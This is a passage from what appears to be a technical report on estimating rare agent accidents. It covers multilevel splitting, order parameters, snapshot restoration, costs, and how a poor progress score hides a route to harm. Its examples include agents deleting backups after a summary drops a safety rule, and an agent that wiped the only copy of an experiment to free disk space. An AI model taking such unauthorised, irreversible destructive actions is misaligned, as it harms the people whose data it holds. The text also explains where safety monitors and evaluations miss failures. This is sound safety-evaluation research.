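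However, runs with equal counts can carry very different risks. In Chen's tests, summarising raised the violation rate by 67 percentage points for a rule that emails must be in English, but did not change it for a rule against disclosing a customer's social security number. Counting is also unreliable when a summary keeps only part of a rule, such as "take care with backups". In 17% of the runs that both assessed, a keyword search and a judge model gave different results on whether the rule had survived. In the inbox run, the count would stay at one throughout because the rule never leaves the history.

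A signal from inside the model might work for both runs. Internal representations made the best bins for short toxic stories, and some evidence suggests they also reflect an agent's plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a small classifier used GPT-OSS-20B's activations during a navigation task to predict the model's next move. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations from after the model had reasoned were best for predicting the next few moves, while those from before contained more information about later moves.

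That evidence is most relevant to step 5, where the agent is about to act. At step 4 the model has no plan to email the lawyer, because nobody has asked it to yet. Its internal state may look like that of an agent that never had the rule, and most such agents are harmless. A classifier would have to detect that a particular rule has stopped influencing the agent, which is harder than predicting the agent's next action.

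### Whether a failed run has a turning point

Splitting works best when the committor rises in many small steps, because the program can copy runs after each step. If a single improbable step raises the committor from nearly zero to nearly one, the program has no basis for choosing which runs to copy before that step, and splitting has little advantage over direct sampling.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for turning points in 2,518 runs of agents that wrote software, operated computers or analysed biological data. In each run, annotators marked the first decision, if any, that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and took the run away from every path that could still solve the task. About 43% of the failed runs had no such decision, and the group concludes that these failures built up gradually.

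This doesn't show that the committor rose gradually in those runs. The annotators judged only the agent's thoughts and actions, not the environment's responses. When a harness drops a safety rule from a summary, the committor may jump even though the agent has made no mistake. An annotator using these definitions could judge every later decision reasonable given what the agent knew, and record a failure with no turning point.

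In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) classed 97% of the failures of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software, as sudden. They mapped which kinds of action follow which in recorded runs, then looked for runs that gradually stopped fitting the map. But nearly all runs fit it almost perfectly, and the group found that fit does not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. A measure that hardly varies can't reveal a gradual decline, so although this result seems to be the opposite of the previous one, the two don't really conflict.

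In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the committor. They built ten websites that record the exact state after each action, then compared successful and failed runs of the same task to find the last state that both had visited. Both outcomes were still possible from that state, since one run went on to succeed and the other to fail. When the failed run then took a wrong branch, most agents did so by opening the wrong item's page. However, a pair of runs doesn't show how likely each outcome was, and the agents' histories could differ even when the website was in the same state.

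The annotations by Rahman and colleagues suggest another order parameter, the number of recent mistakes. In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In the computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may arise because mistakes are common throughout runs on hard tasks, rather than because one mistake causes the next. The count would also be difficult to automate. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. A 4-billion-parameter model that the group trained for this task did better.

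### Whether midway signals foretell the outcome

An order parameter must provide information about a run's outcome before the run ends. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty provides it. Five models answered difficult research questions with a search engine, eight times each. At every step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the group computed four further measures from its token probabilities.

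Each of the five measures was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end of the run. None of the measures exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. Combining the measures did not help.

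Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Its confidence in an abandoned line has little to do with whether the final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

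The table shows what such figures would mean for a splitting program that copies the 10% of runs with the highest risk scores. It gives the share of later failures that those runs would contain, assuming that failures are rare and that the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| AUROC | Failures in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 18% |
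| 0.73 | 34% |
| 0.85 | 57% |

If the program used the uncertainty measures at the halfway point to choose which runs to copy, more than four in five failures would come from runs it had not copied. Those runs would have large weights, so the estimate would vary widely, as it did when a toxicity score guided the early part of a story.

Cho and colleagues obtained better forecasts from the pattern of an agent's actions. For SWE-agent, the AUROC was 0.66 after a tenth of the run, 0.73 at the halfway point and 0.77 at the end. On a second set of coding runs, it was 0.72 after a tenth and fell to 0.68 by the end. Because the second forecast was available so early and didn't improve, it may partly reflect how hard the task is. Task difficulty could help a company decide which jobs to watch, but it wouldn't help a sampler that repeats one job, because all the runs would be equally difficult.

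AUROC also depends on which runs the tester compares. In the 81 runs from *Governance Decay*, losing the rule predicts violations with an AUROC of only 0.66, because most of the safe runs had lost the rule too. If only one summary in 1,000 dropped the rule, the AUROC would be above 0.99, provided violations had no other cause. A missing rule also stays missing until somebody restores it, unlike confidence in a line of search. The poor results for uncertainty therefore don't rule out an early signal for this kind of drift, but the tester has to know what to look for.

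### A Markov chain as an approximate committor

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the chance that a run will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert first chooses a few yes/no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The answers define the state, and the program ignores everything else about the run. It then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. For example, 31 of 184 recorded moves from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, so the estimated probability is 17%.

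Some possible moves never appear in the records, and treating them as impossible would be dangerous. ProbGuard therefore adds a small number $\alpha$ to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. If $n_{ij}$ of the $n_i$ moves from state $i$ led to state $j$, and $k_i$ moves are possible from $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+\alpha k_i}.$$

The chance $q_m(i)$ of reaching an unsafe state within $m$ steps then follows from

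$$q_m(i) = \sum_j \hat P(j \mid i)\, q_{m-1}(j),$$

with $q$ equal to 1 in unsafe states and $q_0$ equal to 0 in all others. This is the committor recursion on a handful of states instead of full histories, with a limit on the number of steps. *SafetyDrift* makes a similar calculation with risk levels. ProbGuard could separate storage agents with the safety rule from those without it if the expert had thought to ask whether the rule was still in the context.

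The monitor gave useful warnings in tests that counted unsafe states. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. For household agents, prompting them again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and they still completed about 80% as many tasks as without the monitor. Stopping the agents instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks than when prompted again.

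When the true rate is very low, the added counts dominate the estimate. With $\alpha = 1$, 184 recorded moves and four possible next states, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. If its true probability were one in a million, the estimate would be about 5,000 times too high. The model could still rank states by risk for a splitting method, which would then estimate the probabilities itself.

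Cho and colleagues compared ProbGuard with their own method, which learns automata from recorded runs. Each automaton has a starting state and one state for each type of action, such as "search" or "edit". For each run, the method records how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred there and how surprising the sequence of states was. A classifier trained on runs with known outcomes then uses these records to predict failure. On SWE-agent runs, the AUROC was 0.799 for this method and 0.683 for ProbGuard. The averages over five sets of runs were 0.817 and 0.641.

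The comparison does not show that learned states are better than hand-chosen ones. The original ProbGuard relies on expert knowledge, but no expert questions existed for these runs, so the group rebuilt it without that knowledge, using the latest action as its state. They tried to keep the comparison fair in other ways by testing 20 configurations on each set and reporting the best. But the classifier could also use message lengths and errors, which the rebuilt chain did not use. Both scores use the whole run, so neither is a forecast from the halfway point.

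### Failed tasks as a substitute for unsafe acts

Much of the evidence about prediction comes from agents that failed at their tasks, which is a different event from doing harm.

| Study | What it counted |
|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues; Menon and colleagues | Departures from an assigned goal |
| Chen; Shen and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Forbidden acts |
| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | Unsafe states |
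| Li and colleagues; Chung and colleagues | Failed tasks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Failed tasks, with a separate audit of unsafe acts |
| Cho and colleagues | Mostly failed tasks, with one set of runs labelled for safety |

The GHOST experiment shows that an agent can break a safety rule much more often with almost no increase in task failures. After a long history, GPT-5.5 completed 89.7% of tasks when the user restated the rule and 88.7% when the user did not. Unsafe completions rose from 1.0% to 12.4% without the restatement, and even a perfect forecast of task failure would have missed almost all of that increase.

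The safety audit by Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe acts, all of them unnecessary for the task and three-quarters irreversible. Some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one such run, which closely resembles the storage accident, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Because the deletion freed disk space, the harmful act made the task more likely to succeed. A sampler guided by signs of task failure might well drop such a run just as it became dangerous.

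Methods developed for task failure may still be useful if researchers train them on safety labels. On the one set of runs labelled for safety, the classifier built by Cho and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.894. About half the runs in that set are unsafe, so a classifier has plenty of unsafe examples to learn from, but a tester looking for an accident that happens once in a million runs may have none.

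## Restarting agents from saved states, and what it costs

Splitting methods restart a run many times from an intermediate step, as do path samplers that keep the beginning of a run and regenerate the rest. If the run is only text, the program can restart it by giving the model the same tokens again. But an agent also changes things outside its conversation. If a copy of the storage agent resumes at step 140 but finds the files as they were after step 188, the snapshots are already gone, so the copy can't show whether the agent would have deleted them.

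### What has to be restored

To restart an agent from a saved state, the tester has to restore the text the language model reads, including any summary the harness has written, and everything the agent's commands can read or change: files, running programs, databases and outside services such as email. The model does not need to be saved, because its next output depends only on the text it reads.

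The saved conversation and files are enough to restart an agent if it works under strict rules. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where its commands run, and rebuilds it later. The system shuts the sandbox down only between actions, after every process has finished. Later actions must not depend on a background program, an open network connection or a live shell session, and all lasting changes must be in designated folders. If an agent breaks these rules, the system leaves its sandbox running.

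Saving only some of the files is riskier. *AgentRewind* (2026) records an agent's working folder with the version-control program git, and can restore deleted files only within the paths it tracks. If the storage agent's temporary directory lay outside those paths, the first copy of the agent to empty it would also empty it for the other copies, which could then not repeat the accident.

A program and the database it uses have to be copied together. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running a Python program with a live connection to a database. Copying only the database leaves the program with outdated information about it, and copying only the program lets changes from one branch leak into the others. The group's tool saved a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, while an established alternative took 8.84 seconds. Both times are short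 compared with an hour-long run.

Outside services are the hardest part to restore, because the tester doesn't control them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rewinding the local files removes the report but leaves the database changed. The paper's system therefore saves each record's original value and, when it rewinds, sends the service a command to restore it. On system and database administration tasks, this and the local snapshots added 1% to 3% to completion time.

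Such compensating commands exist only for actions that a service can undo, and an email that somebody has read can't be undone. They also restore a single shared service, so each copy of the agent running at the same time needs its own service. When a sampler runs a thousand copies at once, it is most practical to simulate the service inside the sandbox. The estimate then applies to the agent using the simulated service rather than the real one. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors.

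### How accurately existing systems restore a run

Engineers have built restorable agents mainly for training, where restarting a failed attempt from the middle takes fewer resources than starting again. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole disk of a coding agent's virtual machine after every turn, together with the matching conversation. It bans background programs, so it never has to save the machine's memory. An agent that normally uses background programs would behave differently under this ban, so a failure rate measured this way might not apply to normal use.

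SPROUT solved more tasks than four independent attempts while using 32% to 52% of their tokens, but a sampler can't expect the same saving. When an attempt fails, SPROUT shows the model the test results, and the model chooses where to resume and writes the first new action. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SPROUT solved 85.8% of tasks. Without this suggested action, it solved 49.6%, not far above the 42.5% for a single ordinary attempt, so most of the benefit came from the guidance. A sampler has to let the agent continue with its ordinary probabilities or correct for the change with importance weights.

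The alternative to a snapshot is replay, in which a program resets the environment and repeats the recorded actions. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to chosen points in simulated households and science experiments, then tried different continuations from each point. They kept a replay only if it agreed with the original run at every step, so the 100% match they report for the retained data results from this selection and does not measure how often replay fails. The selection could also bias a sampler. If a network timeout contributed to an accident, the replay would usually lack the timeout, so the program would discard the replay and lose the states closest to the accident.

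*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how often a restored copy diverges from the original. The researchers tested each of an agent's proposed actions in a separate virtual machine restored to the current state, including its memory and a full copy of its disk, and compared the results with what happened on the main machine. Of 237,709 states, 2,298 (0.97%) did not match. The researchers labelled about 40 of these mismatches by hand and attributed roughly 70% of those to changes in web pages, such as a different advertisement. The rest came from differences in how programs ran. For example, installing Spotify took four seconds on the main machine and more than five on a copy.

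A sampler can tolerate some of these mismatches, because a continuation only has to occur with the right probability, not reproduce the original future. A changing advertisement, for example, is part of the environment's ordinary randomness. But a delay caused by running several copies at once is an error, as are the broken network connections that the group had to repair after each restoration. Even small errors matter when the event is very rare. Suppose the true accident rate is one in a million. If restoration disturbed 1% of states, and one in 1,000 disturbed runs ended in an accident, the disturbance alone would produce accidents at ten times the true rate.

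A tester could look for such errors by pausing and restoring ordinary runs halfway through, then comparing how often some common mistake occurs in those runs and in uninterrupted ones. This would reveal large disturbances but not one that affected only the rarest accidents.

Branching has worked less well for databases than for virtual machines. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of agent work, with a two-hour limit for each. None of the six completed all five. In a tree search of 1,000 steps, the database service Neon finished 33 steps because it allows only 20 live branches at once. Dolt, another database, finished 170 because reads became slower as branches accumulated.

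Despite this result, the widely used database PostgreSQL could run one of the five tests that was much like a stage of splitting. The test started 1,000 short-lived branches from a single state, and PostgreSQL could handle it by copying the whole database for each branch. This works only if no program is connected to the original during the copying, but an idle saved state can meet that condition. Copying a company's full customer database for each branch would be impractical, but a test environment can use a small database.

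### A splitting calculation for a one-in-a-million event

Suppose an accident has a probability of one in a million, and a tester divides the path to it into six levels, the sixth being the accident itself. A run that has reached one level has a one in ten chance of reaching the next. The tester starts 1,000 runs from the first prompt. At each later stage, as in forward flux sampling, the tester starts 1,000 more from the roughly 100 states saved at the previous level, about ten from each.

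With $M$ runs per level, the squared relative error is $54/M$, the same as for six such stages of forward flux sampling. At 1,000 runs per level, the relative error is about 23% and the calculation takes 6,000 runs, of which 5,000 start partway through. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million complete runs for the same accuracy, roughly 3,100 times as many.

The tester doesn't know in advance where to put the levels so that one run in ten will pass each one. Adaptive methods place them during the calculation, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) reports that with many runs, this gives the same variance as fixed levels in the best positions. The saving of 3,100 times depends more on two other assumptions, that the order parameter is perfect and that the copies are independent.

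### How the saving shrinks

A perfect order parameter means that all runs arriving at a level have the same chance of ending in the accident. For an agent, this has to include the effect of the time left before the job ends. Suppose instead that only a share $f_k$ of the runs arriving at level $k$ can still end in the accident, all with equal chances, and that the order parameter doesn't distinguish them from the rest. A trial is then useful only if it reaches the next level in one of these states, which has a probability of $0.1 f_k$ instead of 0.1. The squared relative error becomes

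$$e^2 = \frac{1}{M}\left[\,9+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(\frac{10}{f_k}-1\right)\right].$$

When every $f_k$ is 1, the bracket is 54, as before. The table shows how many runs the tester would need to keep the error at 23%. At the last two levels before the accident, the average chance of an accident is already one in ten and one in 100, so $f_k$ can't be lower than those values. The last two rows use these limits where they apply.

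| Arriving runs that can still end in the accident | Runs needed | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 3,100 times |
| One in 2 | 11,600 | 1,600 times |
| One in 10 | 56,000 | 330 times |
| One in 100 | 456,000 | 41 times |
| One in 1,000 | 3.5 million | 5 times |

The last row could describe an accident that happens only when a summary leaves out the safety rule. In this example, one summary in 1,000 leaves it out, and the order parameter counts moved files. With only 1,000 runs per level, usually none of the states saved at the first level would contain the faulty summary, and the estimate would then be zero. Forward flux sampling of the ion pair can fail in the same way.

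*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for a method that repeatedly replaces the least advanced run with a copy of another. If the order parameter is the committor, the squared relative error with $N$ runs is $\ln(1/p)/N$, or $13.8/N$ for a one-in-a-million event. Any other order parameter can only increase this error, by an amount that grows with the variance of the committor among states at the same level. The proof assumes continuous motion, but an agent's state can change abruptly, as when one command deletes a thousand files, so for agents the formula is only a guide. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) reports tests on simple physical models in which a poor order parameter could also make the error shrink much more slowly than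 usual as runs were added. The problem disappeared when the committor was the order parameter.

The assumption that copies are independent also fails. Runs continued from one saved state share everything that happened before it, and after several rounds of copying, most runs may share a single early history. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes a calculation in which all 20 final paths descended from two of the original ones. Shared ancestry does no harm if the order parameter is perfect, because the ancestors make no difference to what follows. If the order parameter is imperfect, 20 accidents descended from two original runs may be little better evidence than two accidents.

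Restarted copies also have to diverge at random. If a cache returned the same model output to all ten copies of a state, the copies would behave identically, and 1,000 runs would provide only as much information as 100. With this fault at every level after the first, the relative error in the example would rise from 23% to about 68%.

### Tokens and money for long runs

To estimate what a set of runs will cost, the tester needs to know how long a run is. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.7 turns for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on software tasks. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every turn, so the total tokens it processes grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. If the conversation grows by $g$ tokens per turn, the agent processes about $gT^2/2$ tokens in a run of $T$ turns.

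In the SPROUT experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 136 steps and 16.6 million tokens per attempt, which corresponds to a $g$ of about 1,800 new tokens per step. For the other four models, $g$ is between 1,500 and 2,200. At 1,800 tokens per turn, a run of 84 turns ends with a conversation of 151,000 tokens and processes 6.4 million tokens in total.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's price as 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. Rereading text cached since the previous turn costs 0.20 dollars per million tokens. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic charged 25% more than the input price to cache text. The same markup would make caching cost 10 dollars per million tokens here. If the agent writes a third of the new tokens and tools return the rest, one run costs about 4.80 dollars: 2.00 for output, 1.50 for caching new text and 1.30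 for rereading old text. Without the cache, the same run would cost more than 50 dollars.

Restarting from saved states avoids rerunning the same beginning. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate the saving in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*. If a shared beginning takes $C_p$ compute and each continuation takes $C_c$, then $K$ separate runs take $K(C_p+C_c)$, whereas $K$ branches take $C_p+KC_c$, a saving of $(K-1)C_p$.

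Suppose the levels in the six-level example are evenly spaced along the run. A trial stops after 14 turns if it reaches the next level, but otherwise it has to continue to the end of the job, because an agent has no state from which an accident is impossible. The 6,000 trials then take as many turns as 3,250 complete runs. The saving in money is a little smaller than the saving in turns, since the agent has to reread a longer conversation on later turns.

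| | Tokens processed | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, 18.5 million runs | 119 trillion | 89 million |
| 6,000 complete runs | 39 billion | 29,000 |
| Splitting, with restored beginnings | 26 billion | 17,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of computing the order parameter. If it is a count of moved files, a short program can compute it at almost no cost, but a judge model is more expensive. If Claude Fable 5.2 also acted as judge, with its own cache of the conversation, and wrote 100 tokens after every turn, it would add about 12,000 dollars and bring the total to 29,000, which cancels the saving from shared beginnings. A judge that reread the whole conversation each time without a cache would add about 210,000 dollars, over ten times the cost of the agent. Judging only every tenth turn would cut the cost by roughly nine-tenths without a cache, but only by about half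 with one, because the judge would still have to store all the new text. It could also miss a run that passes a level and falls back between two checks.

An imperfect order parameter multiplies the total cost. If only one in ten arriving runs could still end in the accident, keeping the error at 23% would raise the cost from $29,000 to about $270,000. If only one in 1,000 could, the cost would be about $16 million. These figures are for a single job with one starting prompt, and estimating the rate for a hundred different jobs might cost a hundred times as much.

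Elapsed time is less of a problem for splitting than for a random walk over whole runs, because only the six stages have to happen in sequence, rather than every step of the walk. If a complete run takes an hour and all 1,000 trials of a stage run at once, the calculation takes about three and a half hours. The tester would need 1,000 sandboxes, which would take up a lot of space if each branch had a full copy of the disk and memory, as in Nguyen and colleagues' work. SPROUT's method of storing only the parts of the disk that have changed would need much less.

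## How a wrong order parameter hides a route to harm

More runs can compensate for a poor order parameter, but a tester who doesn't know it is poor will stop at the planned number and may get a precise-looking estimate that is far too low. The danger is greatest when an agent can reach the same harm by several routes and the order parameter tracks only some of them.

### An accident with two routes

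Suppose the storage agent can destroy the only copy of the customer records in two ways. In one run in a million, it moves backups into the temporary directory a few at a time and finally empties the directory. In one run in 100,000, it starts the job by writing a clean-up script with a mistake in it. It then works for hours without touching a backup, and at the end it runs the script, which deletes the backups from their original folders. The true probability of an accident is the sum, 11 in a million. (These numbers are invented.)

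The tester counts moved backups and runs the six-stage splitting calculation with 1,000 runs per stage. The count rises steadily on the folder route, so the calculation estimates that route's probability well, with a typical error of 23%. On the script route, the count stays at zero until the backups are gone. The program therefore never copies a run with the faulty script, and the later stages start from agents that have moved some backups but have not written that script. The script accident can occur only in the 1,000 runs that start from the first prompt, where the expected number of such accidents is 0.01.

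In about 99 of every 100 repetitions of the whole calculation, the script accident doesn't occur. The estimate is then close to one in a million, an eleventh of the true value. In the other repetition, a single run from the first prompt ends in the script accident. Because that run represents a thousandth of the total probability, the estimate jumps to about one in 1,000, some 90 times the true value. The average is still right:

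$$0.99\times10^{-6} + 0.01\times\left(10^{-3}+10^{-6}\right) = 1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

If a careful tester repeated the calculation ten times, there would be a 90% chance that all ten estimates were close to one in a million. The tester would then report that figure with a standard error of 7%. No statistical check on those runs could reveal the problem, because an agent that never wrote faulty scripts would have produced the same kind of data.

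For a 95% chance of seeing the script accident, the tester needs about 300,000 runs from the first prompt. Splitting adds another 1.5 million runs from later stages, but these runs don't help find it. With the same total number of runs, direct sampling would have less than a fifth of splitting's variance. Splitting therefore has a gain below 1 here, as it did when a toxicity score guided the short stories.

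### Why several routes cause trouble

*A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) studies when splitting stays efficient as an event becomes rarer. Its standard is asymptotic optimality, which roughly means that the work needed for a given relative error grows more slowly than any power of $1/p$. The paper shows that the levels must be consistent with the most likely path to the event, and that even well-chosen levels often fall short of the standard. In the storage example, the most likely path runs through the script, but the levels fit only the folder route.

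*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* describes a computer experiment with the same difficulty. A particle moves at random over a surface with two deep wells connected by an upper and a lower channel. The experiment estimates the probability that a particle starting beside the left-hand well reaches the right-hand well before falling back. About three-quarters of this probability comes from paths through the upper channel.

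The table compares two order parameters at a temperature where the probability is about $6\times10^{-11}$. Each calculation used 100 copies, and the researchers repeated it six million times. The first four rows cover only calculations in which at least one particle reached the right-hand well.

| | Distance from the left-hand well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in which all successful particles used the upper channel | 51% | 0.04% |
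| Their average estimate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calculations in which all successful particles used the lower channel | 48% | 99% |
| Their average estimate | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average over all calculations | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With horizontal position as the order parameter, only four in 10,000 of the successful calculations relied entirely on the upper channel, but their estimates were nearly 8,000 times those from the lower channel. Someone who repeated the calculation 100 times would usually get an average of less than a third of the true value. The method is correct on average, but it looks biased until it has been repeated enough times to include the rare, very large estimates, a problem researchers call apparent bias. Until then, the error bars are also far too narrow, because the missing estimates account for most of the variance. Leaving out the 1,000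 largest of the six million estimates reduced the average by about 85%.

A second experiment confirmed that the number of routes was the cause. On a surface with one path between the wells, four order parameters performed about equally well. When the researchers reshaped the surface to have two paths, horizontal position became much less reliable than the other three, although the probability was about the same. They conclude that a good order parameter keeps the routes in similar proportions at every level. The count of moved backups falls far short of this standard, because the script route accounts for about one in 10,000 of the runs that reach the first level but ten in 11 of the accidents.

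Coarse scores can also cause a real bias, which more repetitions will not remove. Adaptive splitting repeatedly replaces the least advanced copies. If the score is a whole number, such as a count of files or a rating from 0 to 10, many copies may tie for last place, and the program must replace all of them to avoid bias. In a test with a true probability of $1.2\times10^{-10}$, a faulty version that replaced only one copy at a time averaged $1.4\times10^{-12}$, about 86 times too low.

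### Distance from breaking a traffic rule

Engineers who test self-driving cars can often write the order parameter as a formula. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, express traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Each rule then has a robustness, a number that shows how far a run is from breaking it. For a rule that a car must always stay more than two metres from other vehicles, with $d_t$ as the distance in metres at time $t$, the robustness is

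$$\min_t\,(d_t - 2).$$

A negative value means the car has broken the rule. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, "eventually" becomes a maximum over time, and "and" takes the smaller of two values, so a program can score complicated rules automatically. It can also score an unfinished run and update the result as the run continues.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested this on a simulated motorway, where a car had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle and then merge back. The only randomness came from the car's perception errors, which were generated by a statistical model trained on real sensor data. Adaptive splitting copied runs from the moment their robustness first fell below the current threshold. It gave better estimates than direct sampling and importance sampling, with fewer simulations.

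A collision also can't easily bypass such an order parameter. Whatever the cause, two cars can't touch without first passing through every smaller distance. The formula is still not the committor, because a car that has lost track of an obstacle 80 metres ahead has the same robustness as one that is tracking it. But every route to a collision eventually lowers the robustness, usually before the crash.

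In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) also start from a computable measure of safety and assume a known distribution of driving conditions. They point out that all failures then lie within the modelled conditions by definition. A formula for distance doesn't protect against conditions the simulation leaves out.

For the storage agent, a tester can define the harm exactly, as deleting a backup without permission. But this definition doesn't measure how close the agent is to causing harm, because the agent can go from full compliance to an unauthorised deletion in one command. The tester therefore has to add a score, which will reflect their own idea of how accidents develop. A judge model that rates how loosely the agent treats the backup rule would probably give the script agent a low score for hours, because it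 appears to be working carefully and hasn't touched a backup.

### Checking with other states, scores and runs

The committor histogram test, which continues many states with the same score, can show that the score leaves out something important, but only if the states come from more than one route. A tester might save 500 storage agents that have each moved 20 backups and continue each one 100 times. All of them would almost certainly be on the folder route. If the number of backups moved is a good measure of progress on that route, the histogram will have a single narrow peak, and the order parameter will pass. Testing 500 agents that have moved no backups would be more relevant, but the chance of including one with the faulty script is only 0.5%.

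A tester can instead repeat the calculation with a very different order parameter. The paper on the two-channel experiment recommends trying several and adding repetitions until their error bars overlap. For the storage agent, one choice might be the number of files its scripts could delete. This would help only if the number rose in stages while the agent was writing the faulty script, so that the program could copy promising drafts. The new estimate would then be about ten in a million, and the tenfold disagreement would show that the first calculation had missed something.

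When two such estimates disagree, the higher one usually deserves more attention. A correctly implemented splitting estimate is never negative and is right on average, so the chance that it is at least ten times too high is at most one in ten. No such limit applies to underestimates, which occur 99% of the time in the storage example.

Taking a majority vote among order parameters would be a mistake, because most of them can miss the same route. In the two-channel experiment, a third order parameter, closeness to the right-hand well, had nearly the same weakness as horizontal position. Without the 1,000 largest estimates, these two gave averages of $0.9\times10^{-11}$ and $1.0\times10^{-11}$, while distance from the left-hand well gave $4.8\times10^{-11}$. A vote would have picked a value about a sixth of the true one. A new order parameter can reveal a missing route only if it rises along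 that route.

A reserve of direct samples requires no such guess, because the tester only checks complete runs for the harm itself. If 10,000 runs contain no accident, the tester can be 95% confident that the routes the splitting calculation missed have a total probability below about three in 10,000. The tester could then report one in a million for the folder route and an upper bound of about three in 10,000 for all other routes together, instead of giving one in a million as the total.

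At the earlier estimate of 4.80 dollars per run, a reserve of 10,000 runs would cost 48,000 dollars, nearly three times as much as the splitting calculation. The 300,000 runs that would probably reveal the script accident would cost about 1.4 million dollars, and even they would probably miss routes much rarer than one in a million.

### Learning the measure of danger from data

SCARCE, which Wang and colleagues applied to mixtures of ordinary and hostile users, learns its order parameter from labelled examples. A neural network maps each example to a point in a high-dimensional space. A formula, which the group calls a ruler, then measures how close a new point is to the known failures, and subset simulation uses this measure as its score.

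The group first tested SCARCE by adding small random changes to images of handwritten digits and estimating how often a classifier changed its answer. The average rate was 0.4%. Subset simulation with a conventional score overestimated this rate by a factor of 2.4, and SCARCE's errors were 400 to 500 times smaller. But a rate of 0.4% is easy to measure by direct sampling, so this is evidence that SCARCE is accurate, not that it can find very rare failures.

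The right order parameter also depends on the problem. One that had worked well on the digits gave an average error of 56.6% when used to estimate how often hostile users could get harmful answers from a chat model, compared with 2.6% for the best one. When the style of attack changed, an estimate that relied on the old calibration was wrong by about 42%. Recalibrating reduced the error to 2.93%, but required labelled failures from the new attack.

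The calibration formula shows what happens when a route is missing from the labels. Let $T$ be the true failure and $A$ the event that the learned score exceeds a threshold. SCARCE estimates $P(A)$ and then calculates

$$P(T) = P(A)\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score highly. Suppose the learned score for the storage agent catches every folder accident, misses every script accident and raises no false alarms. Then $P(A)$ is one in a million, precision is 1 and recall is 1/11, so the formula gives the correct 11 in a million. But if all the labelled accidents came from the folder route, the tester would measure a recall of 1 and report one in a million.

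Wang and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that with 95% confidence their estimate is at most 20 times its target. They prove no such limit on underestimates, and the target depends on the labelled data. If the script accidents resembled the folder accidents in the learned space, SCARCE might still find them, but their results with a new attack style suggest that testers shouldn't rely on this.

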